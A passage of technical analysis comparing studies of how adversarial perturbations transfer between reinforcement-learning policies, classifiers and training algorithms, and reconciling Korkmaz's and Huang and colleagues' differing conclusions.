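A transfer ratio would be misleading here. The supervised network's perturbations did about twice as much harm to the reinforcement-trained network as that network's own perturbations did, without a correction for noise, which the study doesn't measure. A ratio of 2 would reflect a poor white-box attack more than an unusually close match between the networks. Experimenters should also check how well a policy's perturbations work on that policy before attributing weak transfer to a difference between source and target.

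Still, unstable gradients are unlikely to explain most of the loss of transfer that Huang and colleagues found. They used FGSM, which takes a single step, so instability between steps could not affect it. Their white-box perturbations also seriously harmed A3C and TRPO policies, so gradients from these policies were effective at least against the policies themselves.

Classifiers are only a partial substitute for control policies. They are useful for studying objectives because every network can train on the same images. But they can't show the effect of visiting different states, because a classifier's answer doesn't change which image comes next. A classifier's mistake also doesn't affect its later answers, whereas missing a ball in Pong can affect the policy's later decisions.

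The comparison by Zou and colleagues is also between supervised and reinforcement learning, not between value-based and policy-gradient methods. The two objectives are similar, because when only the correct class is rewarded, the average REINFORCE update is the supervised update multiplied by the probability of sampling that class. The reinforcement-trained network trained for 2,000 passes through the data and the supervised network for 100, so training length could have contributed to the difference. The main perturbations had an l2 length of 7, equivalent to changing each of an image's 3,072 values by about 0.13, which is far above the budgets that halved returns in Atari.

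### Can weak directions be independent of the algorithm?

Korkmaz concludes that high-sensitivity directions don't depend on the training algorithm, while Huang and colleagues found that perturbations become less effective when the algorithm changes. The results conflict much less than the conclusions do, partly because Korkmaz tested only variants of double DQN, not transfer between algorithm families.

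The experiments also compared the harm against different baselines. Korkmaz tested whether a direction from one policy harms another far more than noise does, while Huang and colleagues tested whether it does as much harm as a white-box perturbation. A direction with a tenth of the white-box effect could therefore count as transferring well by Korkmaz's measure but poorly by Huang and colleagues' measure.

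Tramèr and colleagues proved a result that explains how policies can share weak directions without having the same weakest one. Under an l2 limit, up to 1/α² (rounded down) mutually perpendicular directions can each keep at least a share α of the white-box effect, as long as the input has that many dimensions. If a fifth of the effect is enough to make a policy fail, a single observation can have 25 such directions. Perturbations from two other policies could then both succeed even if the perturbations were perpendicular to each other.

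In experiments with digit classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perturbation directions that fooled one fully connected network, and about 25 of these also fooled another. For two convolutional networks, which are more like Atari policies, the averages were 15 and 2. Two networks can therefore share some of these directions even when most of those found on one don't work on the other.

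Transfer between algorithms also depends on the type of perturbation. Korkmaz obtained the most consistent results with the elastic-net method, which produces sparse perturbations. The l1 perturbations that transferred so well between algorithms in Huang and colleagues' experiments were also sparse. Transfer weakened most clearly for perturbations spread over the whole screen, which depend on the policies' gradients agreeing across thousands of small entries.

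Both sets of results make sense if all policies for a game depend on some decisive parts of the screen, but policies from different families differ more in how they respond to the rest. This explanation is weaker than Korkmaz's claim, and it is compatible with Korkmaz's earlier finding that training against perturbations moves a policy's sensitivity towards broader, smoother patterns.
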